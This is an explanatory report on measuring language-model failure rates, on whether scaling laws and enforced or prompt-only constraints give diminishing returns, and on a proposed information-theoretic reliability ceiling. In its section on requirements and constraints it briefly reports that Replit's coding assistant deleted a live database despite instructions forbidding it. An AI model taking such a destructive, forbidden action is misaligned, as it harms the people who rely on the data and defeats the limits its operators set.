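# Diminishing returns from model scale and explicit constraints in reducing language model failures

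## What is a failure rate, and what counts as diminishing returns?

Large language models generate text, including computer code, and some of it is wrong. Developers reduce these errors mainly by training a larger or stronger model, or by setting explicit constraints on what the model may produce. It is hard to tell whether either method has diminishing returns, because people use "diminishing returns" for at least three different claims, and the failure rate can change several-fold depending on how failures are counted.

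A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model's size is its number of parameters, usually in the billions. During training, an algorithm runs the network over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gives more probability to whatever comes next. Developers then train it further on worked examples, human ratings or answers that a program can check. Size is therefore only one reason a model may be stronger than another. It may also have been trained on more or better data, with more computing power, or by a better method.

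Given a prompt, the trained network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model can therefore solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, but setting it to zero does not fully eliminate the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available, and results still differed between runs. Possible causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the changing load on the provider's servers.

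### Which tasks, and by what standard?

A failure rate is the share of attempts at a defined set of tasks that do not meet a stated standard of correctness. Changing the tasks or the standard can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

Reliability engineers use a stricter measure. Rabanser and colleagues give the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. To apply it, people must agree on what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Nobody has settled any of these for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. For example, the paper describes an airline's customer-service agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The agent succeeds if judged by the final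 booking but fails if judged by the airline's rules.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used a test in which agents handle simulated customer requests. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly, so the faulty tasks had caused part of the measured failure rate.

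The choice of tasks matters just as much. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, assembled 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. But they kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A 3 percent failure rate on these prompts is therefore a rate on questions chosen because models get them wrong, not on easy questions in general.

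### One attempt or several?

Most published results give pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. An unlabeled failure rate is one minus pass@1. Two other measures cover repeated attempts.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) traces it to research on code generation by Kulal and colleagues (2019) and Chen and colleagues (2021). Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where one success in several attempts isn't enough because each customer needs a good answer.

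If a model solves a task 9 times in 10 and its attempts are independent, the chance that four attempts all succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 0.9999. The model's failure rate on this task is therefore 10 percent for a single attempt, 34 percent by pass^4 and 0.01 percent by pass@4.

In practice, evaluators know only a count of successes, not the true success probability. The usual estimator of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.60. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fourth power would overstate pass^4 on average. Estimates from small counts are somewhat uncertain in any case. *A Hierarchical Statistical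 Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even ten successes in ten runs would not establish that the true probability is one.

An average over tasks also hides how failures are spread across them. A model that scores 90 percent at pass@1 on ten tasks may solve each task nine times in ten, in which case the figures above apply. Or it may solve nine of the tasks every time and the tenth never, in which case pass@4 and pass^4 are both 0.90, because repeating a task doesn't change the result. Rabanser and colleagues consider the second kind of model much easier to deploy, since its users can find the task it fails and add a safeguard for it.

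Real results lie somewhere between these extremes, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts by each of several models at 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the Grok model solved 20 of the tasks at least once and the Opus model only 17, so Grok leads on pass@8, by 80 percent to 68. But Opus solved six tasks all eight times and Grok just one, so on pass^8 Opus leads by 24 percent to 4. With so few tasks, a gap of three could be luck. The prompts of Kelly and colleagues make the same point on a larger scale. They come in families of four close variants. The best five models reach 96 to 98 percent at pass@1 and 100 percent at a family version of pass@4, but average only 85.8 percent at family pass^4, which demands consistent success across a family. (Kelly and colleagues call this dependable level of performance the "reliability floor". A floor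 in the sense used below is a failure rate.)

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one, and criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, too often from a single run. Pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model. It neither predicts nor limits what further training could achieve, so it should be read with some care as a measure of latent ability, which is how researchers often use it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, uses it to measure how far training has expanded a model's reasoning. Pass@k also overstates how useful a system is when nothing can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Four attempts at a program are useful if a test suite can pick out the one that works, but four attempts at a refund decision, with no way to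 check them, are about as useful as one.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a developer improves a system in steps of equal cost and measures the failure rate after each. "Diminishing returns" might then mean that each step removes fewer percentage points of failure than the last, or that each step removes a smaller proportion of the remaining failures. It might also mean that the failure rate approaches a floor above zero, and that more steps of the same kind would never bring it below that floor.

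In one of the table's two series, every step halves the failure rate. The other adds 2 percentage points of unremovable failure to each of those rates.

| Step | Failure rate | Points removed | Proportion removed | Failure rate with 2 unremovable points | Points removed | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | – | – | 22% | – | – |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 50% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
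| 2 | 5% | 5 | 50% | 7% | 5 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 50% | 4.5% | 2.5 | 36% |

The halving series shows diminishing returns only in percentage points. Each step is as effective as the last in the sense a user probably cares about, because the average number of tasks per failure doubles every time, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40. The other series shows all three kinds of diminishing returns. Each step removes fewer percentage points and a smaller proportion of the remaining failures, and the failure rate approaches a floor of 2 percent. The tenth step removes only about 1 percent of the remaining failures, and however many more steps the developer takes, the system will still fail at least once in every 50 tasks on average.

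Shrinking percentage-point reductions are weak evidence of anything, because they eventually occur with any method that keeps working. A failure rate that starts at 20 percent, for example, cannot fall by 10 points three times. Shrinking proportional reductions are more informative, but they do not prove that the failure rate has a floor above zero. If the rate at the nth measurement is 20/n percent, the series runs 20, 10, 6.7, 5, 4. The proportion removed at each step falls from 50 percent to 33, 25 and 20, yet the failure rate continues towards zero. A floor above zero, however, always makes the proportions shrink eventually.

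Whether returns are diminishing also depends on what counts as a step. The first, second, fourth and eighth values of that last series are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, which is the halving series again. Each additional unit of computing power therefore removes a smaller proportion of the remaining failures, while each doubling removes the same proportion. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's average prediction error from its size, data or computing power, usually work in multiples, but budgets are set in sums of money. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same curve shows diminishing returns, and both can be right. A floor stays at the same failure rate whichever unit is used.

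Which failures remain depends on the method used to reduce them. A simple program might catch the 2 points of failures that no larger model removes, and a larger model may remove failures that the program misses.

### Requirements, constraints and contracts

Explicit constraints can be written requirements or enforced constraints. A written requirement is a rule that the model is given but may not follow. An enforced constraint is a rule that software applies to the output by blocking, rejecting or repairing whatever breaks it. For example, a paper form with "day/month/year" printed under the date box has a written requirement, and some people will still put the month first. A booking website that won't accept the page until the box holds a valid date has an enforced constraint. An enforced constraint removes only the failures its rule covers, so the website will still accept a valid date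 that is wrong.

With language models, the written requirement is usually in the prompt. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Enforcing that rule would have meant denying the assistant permission to delete the database.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides constraints more finely, according to what can break them. A "prompt-only" constraint fails whenever the model makes a mistake or someone gives it a contrary instruction. A "code-checked" constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A "capability-bound" constraint does not fail, because the model never receives the tool it would need to break it. The paper examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. Of the constraints that these programs include in their requests to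 the model, 67 percent are prompt-only.

Weng and colleagues use "contract", an older term from software engineering, for the full set of conditions around such a call. Bertrand Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) builds on work by Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra on proving programs correct, and explains the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the package is too heavy or the client has not paid. In software, the client's side becomes a precondition, which the calling program must satisfy, and the courier's side becomes a postcondition, which the called component must guarantee. A failed precondition means the bug is in the caller, while a failed postcondition means it is in the component.

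A contract in this sense states conditions but does not enforce them. In Meyer's longer chapter *Design by Contract*, preconditions and postconditions are first an aid to design and documentation, and only then something to check while the program runs. Meyer argued against redundant checks because they add complexity and therefore bugs. That advice suits components whose code determines their behaviour but is a poor fit for a language model, whose postcondition, as Weng and colleagues put it, never holds by construction and holds only where the program checks it.

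Calls can also have checks without having the right ones. In their sample, 82 percent of the calls had checks both before and after, but only 5.3 percent satisfied the full contract that the call's job required. The second figure depends on how strict the ideal contract is. AI agents wrote the ideal contracts from a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the results.

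### Why the last few percent matter

Raising a model's success rate by one point, from 98 to 99 percent, halves its failures. How much that is worth depends on whether someone checks the model's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable as an autonomous system.

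Industries that automate dangerous work set much stricter targets, and Rabanser and colleagues quote two of them. In aviation, the target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives the same figure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and allows less severe failures more often: on the order of one per 10 million flight hours for hazardous failures, one per 100,000 for major ones and one per 1,000 for minor ones. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, lead to catastrophe.

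The other target comes from the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that automatically shut down a chemical plant. Rabanser and colleagues say that its highest grade, SIL 4, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. That is the strict end of the SIL 4 range, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 each time the equipment is needed, for equipment that has to act only occasionally.

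These figures can't be compared directly with benchmark scores, because they count only dangerous failures, per flight hour or per demand, while a benchmark counts every wrong answer, including harmless ones. People do not meet these targets. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Control systems*, assumes that a plant operator responding to an alarm will typically fail 1 time in 10, and at best 1 time in 100. Engineers reach the stricter targets by putting independent protections around fallible parts.

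Still, the distance helps show why the difference between the two series matters. If every failure were dangerous, a method that starts at 2.5 percent and halves the failure rate at each step would need eight more steps to enter the SIL 4 band and twelve to reach its strict end, while a method with a floor of 2 percent would never enter the band.

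## What do scaling laws predict about failures?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. They show fairly clearly that loss falls by less and less as models grow, but loss is only loosely connected to how often a model fails at a task. Part of the disagreement over whether scaling has "hit a wall" comes from treating loss and failure rate as the same thing.

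### Loss, and a formula for it

A language model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is its average error over every token in a text, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of one half, the error on that token is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of one half, with the sign reversed). If the probability is one in ten, the error is 2.3. The loss can't reach zero on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

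At the end of pretraining, the stage in which the network only learns to predict text, developers usually measure loss on text they kept out of training.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the law that still frames the debate. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and described the resulting losses with one formula:

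L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, which Hoffmann and colleagues equate with the unpredictability of the text. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third for its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

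With those constants, the size term shrinks as follows:

| Parameters | Size term | Loss with unlimited data | Proportion of that loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.04 | – |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 9% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.76 | 5% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.03 | 1.72 | 2% |

Each tenfold increase in model size cuts the size term by 54 percent, however large the model already is, and halving the term always takes about 7.7 times the parameters. The size term can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the total loss can't fall below E, which stays at 1.69. Each tenfold increase therefore removes a smaller proportion of the total loss than the one before.

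The training data must grow too, because halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. The computing power needed for training, or "compute", is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times the compute.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, which went against common practice at the time. An earlier law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla's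 smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher, and its extra data lowers it by 0.09. Despite being smaller, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

### How firm are the constants?

A later refit gave similar values for the size term. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. They give size terms of 0.36, 0.16, 0.07 and 0.03 for the four sizes in the table, and halving the term takes 7.3 times as many parameters instead of 7.7.

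The other terms changed more. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. First, Hoffmann and colleagues rounded their published constants, which alone shifted the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Second, their fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit, which also produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, halving the size and data terms together takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90.

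The estimate of the floor, E, rose from 1.69 to 1.82. This increase of 0.13 is larger than the size term for a model with 100 billion parameters. No one observes E directly. It is the loss the formula predicts as the other two terms approach zero, far beyond any model in the data, so the estimate depends heavily on how the curve is fitted.

More recent work finds the same weakness in any long extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted this formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses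 with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The advice about how to divide a budget between model size and data seems more reliable, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and still confirmed that advice.

So the formula is good evidence that a larger model of the same design, trained in the same way, will have a lower loss, and that each further reduction will require a larger increase in scale. It is a poor guide to exactly where the loss would stop falling.

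### From loss to failures

Even if we knew the minimum loss, E, exactly, we could not treat it as a minimum failure rate. E measures how unpredictable text is, and much of that unpredictability is harmless. A model cannot predict with certainty whether a writer will use "big" or "large", but it doesn't need to in order to add two numbers correctly.

Loss averages over all the tokens in a text, while success at a task may depend on a handful of them. This makes it possible for failures to fall suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose the task is to produce a ten-digit number exactly, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 50 percent to 80, 95 and 99 percent, the loss on those digits falls from 0.69 to 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01. The failure rate goes from 99.9 percent to 89, 40 and 10. Two thirds of the loss has gone by the second figure,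 and a user would barely have noticed. (Tasks with many steps have the same arithmetic on a larger scale.)

On another task, the failure rate may fall slowly as loss falls, or stop falling. The history of MMLU results has all of these phases. Scores reported by the newsletter Understanding AI imply failure rates of 67.6 percent for GPT-2, 56.1 percent for GPT-3, 13.6 percent for GPT-4, 11.3 percent for GPT-4o and 9.8 percent for GPT-4.1. Guessing would give 75 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model could legitimately get its failure rate much below that. The small improvements across the last three models are therefore not good evidence that models are approaching their own limits.

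Models can also fail less often while loss stays the same. The best evidence comes from two documents that leading developers published in late 2026, during a debate about how to slow down AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, discloses the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes using loss to set common limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

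Models with nearly equal loss can differ widely in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses are almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

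A model can gain points on a capability index by solving harder problems while remaining erratic on easy ones, so the index is not a measure of failure rate. But because the index is made of benchmark results, a model that gains 22 points must be failing less often at something. A formula that predicts only pretraining loss would not have predicted any of this improvement.

So far, people have mostly worked out which tasks a model can manage at a given loss after the fact. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, and that he expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. His forecast doesn't name a task, let alone a failure rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,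 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked on seeing the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that the OpenAI post itself names, including that loss is detached from evaluations one can act on and that its floor is unknown.

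### Is a straight line bad news?

Charts of scaling laws nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. A power law without a floor is a straight line on such a chart, so it looks like steady progress.

Critics of scaling argue that the straight lines in scaling-law plots show severe diminishing returns. In the 2020 law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of minus 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Hoffmann's law predicts a smaller but still large increase of 50 or 90 times to halve the part of the loss that training can remove, and each further halving multiplies the compute by the same factor again. On this reading, developers have kept progress going mainly by using exponentially more compute.

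The arithmetic is correct, but its significance is disputed because it was already known. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the essayist Gwern takes "diminishing returns" to mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a model that costs ten times as much and improves by the predicted amount supports the theory, and only a shortfall would show that scaling had stopped working.

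The two sides are asking different questions, how much an improvement costs and how accurate a forecast is. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs to know both, as well as how much the improvement is worth.

In late 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the stronger claim in *CONFIRMED* that the slowdown had arrived. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that adding more chips no longer brought the same gains in intelligence, and a journalist's report that improvements were slowing with OpenAI's forthcoming model, Orion. Marcus wrote that "scaling is running out" and that there was no principled solution to models making things up.

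OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. By Kaplan's figures, it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o without any real change in pretraining loss. These figures give the report some support. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differs little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stages of training.

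But the models didn't plateau. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), an ongoing thread of short posts, observes that the best scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, roughly when Marcus declared the plateau. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The scores of Anthropic's models accelerated similarly about a year later.

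Loss itself then began falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which come from a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

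Marcus was therefore right that better pretraining contributed little for a few years at one leading company, which is a narrower claim than the headline. That period seems to be over, and other methods kept improving the models during it. The complaint that models make things up is separate, because it concerns how often they fail, and an index of capability can't settle it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet apply Gwern's test to these figures, because it requires loss plotted against compute and OpenAI published loss plotted against time. Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but also asks for a plot of loss against compute.

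### An old forecast for computer programs

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the scaling trend to forecast how often AI-generated programs would pass their tests. It estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the pass rate from about 65 percent to about 75 percent. A billion-dollar version of the model would reach only about 80 percent, and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent.

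CSET described these as sharply diminishing returns, which they are when measured in percentage points. Converted to failure rates, the figures are 35, 25, 20 and 10 percent. The first tenfold increase in budget removes 29 percent of the failures, and the second removes 20 percent of the remainder. The last step multiplies the budget by a thousand and halves the failures, a reduction of about 21 percent for each tenfold increase. After the first step, the forecast proportional return is nearly constant and shows no sign of a floor, though it is very low for the money.

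CSET's forecast of what models would do failed almost at once. CSET noted that record pass rates were already higher than it had projected, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the best models as having near-perfect accuracy at generating code, but much lower accuracy at work that takes an agent many steps. The two sources may rely on different tests, and near-perfect results on short programs are weak evidence of how models would do on large software projects. But those results did not require a trillion-dollar model. The forecast varied only the budget and held methods fixed, and changes in methods turned out to matter more.

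### Why size is a poor measure of progress

The constants in Hoffmann's law apply to one way of building and training a model. Cleaner data, a better network design or a better training algorithm gives a different curve. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, switching to it is equivalent to tripling the compute under the old method, and the model need not be larger.

Developers also stopped using the formula to choose model size. The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models far beyond that ratio because small models are cheap to run. Two models of equal size may therefore have been trained on very different amounts of text.

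Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 showed that outsiders had been wrong to assume that better models must be bigger. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth in raw compute. Chinchilla's training used about 1/170 of that amount. With the methods of 2022, Hoffmann's law predicts that a 170-fold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by 55 to 60 percent. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that compute tracks the frontier of capability less closely than people expect, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

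Scale still matters, and McCandlish calls compute an essential foundation for research. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations.

The effects of algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates their separate contributions by comparing the trend in capabilities with the compute used to train each model. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements are worthwhile only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a network design that runs only part of the model for each token makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times the compute 4 times as efficient.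 The larger gain requires both the design and the scale, so any division of credit between them is partly a convention.

Comparing this year's best model with last year's mixes the effect of size with the effects of data, algorithms and reinforcement learning, and developers rarely disclose any of these. To isolate the effect of size on failures, researchers need a set of models from one developer that differ in little except their number of parameters.

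## Is there a failure rate that no model can beat?

Some tasks have a failure rate that no model can beat. If the right answer depends on information missing from the prompt, even a perfect model has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Writing a fully specified proof or program has no minimum failure rate of this kind. Several papers also prove that every language model must produce falsehoods, but these proofs don't give a rate, and a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer.

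Majumdar, a researcher at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, turned the point about incomplete prompts into a general theory in 2026. According to the theory, every task has a "reliability ceiling" that no model can exceed, whatever its size.

### How much the prompt reveals

The theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an answer, written H(Y), is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. Entropy is zero if the answer never varies. If eight answers are equally likely, it is three bits, because each question can halve the possibilities.

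The mutual information between prompt and answer, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which reading the prompt reduces that uncertainty. It equals the entropy of the answer if the prompt fully determines the answer, and zero if the prompt gives no information about it.

The reliability ceiling is the ratio of the two:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose a travel assistant books seats on eight equally popular flights. Each prompt names the flight but not the seat type, and half of travellers want a window and half want an aisle. The right booking has four bits of entropy, three for the flight and one for the seat. The prompt supplies the three bits for the flight, so R* is 0.75.

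A larger model can't raise this figure, because it sees the same prompt. Every model converts the prompt into internal numbers and then converts those into an output. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing a signal cannot add information about something else. If T is the model's internal version of the prompt and Ŷ is its output, then:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

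This argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the design of the network or the amount of training data. A better model loses less of the information in the prompt, but no model can recover a seat preference that the prompt never contained. Majumdar also equates the irreducible loss E in Hoffmann's scaling law with the uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt, averaged over all the tasks in the training text.

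### Missing information and lasting ambiguity

The shortfall, 1 − R*, has two parts, which Majumdar calls the resolvable gap and the subjective gap. The resolvable gap comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as the traveller's seat preference, a company's existing code or the result of a medical test. The subjective gap comes from lasting ambiguity, where the right answer depends on something with no fixed value, such as a reader's taste.

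In the travel example, the whole shortfall of 0.25 comes from missing information. If the booking form adds the seat preference to the prompt, R* rises to 1. Majumdar proves that extra context never lowers the ceiling and can raise it by at most the size of the resolvable gap. This result applies to documents from a search, worked examples in the prompt and the output of tools such as calculators.

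This is one way constraints can remove failures that scale cannot. A written requirement that states the traveller's preference supplies the missing information. An enforced constraint helps only if whoever wrote the rule knew the preference, because software that rejects invalid seat numbers will still accept both window and aisle seats.

The two gaps give three classes of task:

| Class | What the prompt lacks | Examples | Highest possible R* |
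|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing | Formal proofs, arithmetic, programs with complete specifications | 1 |
| Ideally verifiable | Information that someone could supply | Factual questions, programs with vague specifications, medical diagnosis | 1, once someone supplies it |
| Unverifiable | Something with no fixed value | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Below 1 |

If models stop improving on complete proofs or programs before they reach a failure rate of zero, the cause must therefore lie elsewhere. The test may contain errors, the training may have gaps, or the problem may be too hard to compute. An R* of 1 means that the prompt determines the answer, but there may be no model that can work it out. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the example of listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. The request is completely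 specified, but for strings of 100 letters the list has about 10^30 entries.

Factual questions fit the scheme less well. "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" has one fixed answer, so the prompt determines it and R* is 1, even for a model that has learned no chemistry. That model's errors come from gaps in its knowledge, which more training could fill. The prompt lacks information only if the question is ambiguous or the answer changes, as with tomorrow's weather. Majumdar counts both ambiguity and missing world knowledge as missing context, which makes the ceiling for factual questions look lower than it is.

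### Why the ceiling is not a success rate

R*, the "reliability ceiling", is the share of the required information that the prompt supplies, not a maximum success rate. In the travel example R* is 0.75, yet no assistant can get more than half of the bookings right, because every booking needs the right seat. With 1,024 flights instead of eight, the prompt supplies 10 of the 11 bits, so R* rises to 0.91, but the best possible success rate is still 50 percent.

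R* can also greatly understate how often an assistant can succeed. Suppose there is only one flight and 90 percent of travellers want a window seat. The prompt contains no information about which seat a traveller wants, so R* is zero, but an assistant that always books a window seat succeeds 90 percent of the time.

For each prompt, the best output is the one that would satisfy the largest share of the people who might have sent it. The share it would leave unsatisfied, averaged over all prompts, is the lowest possible failure rate for any model that has to reply without asking a question. If 4 percent of requests leave out a preference on which users are evenly split between two options, and the rest are complete, that rate is 2 percent. Scaling would not lower it, but adding a form field that asks for the preference might eliminate these failures.

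R* is also hard to interpret for tasks with many acceptable outputs. A request for a limerick about a cat leaves nearly all of the wording open, so R* is very low if each text counts as a different answer. But if every reader would accept any competent limerick, a model never has to fail.

Majumdar handles this partly by treating outputs that do the same job as one output. Two programs that pass the same tests then count as the same answer, so R* for a completely specified program is 1 even though many different texts would satisfy the specification. This is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling, like the failure rate, depend on the chosen standard of correctness.

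Majumdar also derives a bound on the failure rate itself, which makes some allowance for multiple acceptable outputs:

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log₂(2N)) / B − R*

N is the largest number of reference answers that one output could satisfy, and B is the most bits that an output of that length could carry. With one flight and an evenly split seat preference, H(Y) is 1, N is 1 and R* is 0. The formula gives a minimum failure rate of zero, but the true minimum is 50 percent.

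The bound is more useful when the prompt leaves much open. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of 1,024 options and the prompt offers no clue, the bound gives a minimum failure rate of 90 percent, while the true minimum is 99.9 percent. Ordinary prose rarely leaves so much open. Hoffmann's estimate of the unpredictability of text, 1.69, is equivalent to about 2.4 bits per token, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could carry up to 15. The first term of the formula is then at most about 0.16, so the bound sets no minimum once the prompt supplies more than roughly 16 percent of the information.

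Majumdar also argues that no checker can be perfectly accurate on a task with lasting ambiguity. This is true when people disagree about which outputs are acceptable, but it doesn't follow merely from their writing different ones. The proof assumes that if everyone accepts the same outputs, taste cannot affect which one a writer produces. But writers with different tastes would write different limericks, and a checker that accepted every competent one could still be right each time.

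### Do benchmark scores reveal a ceiling?

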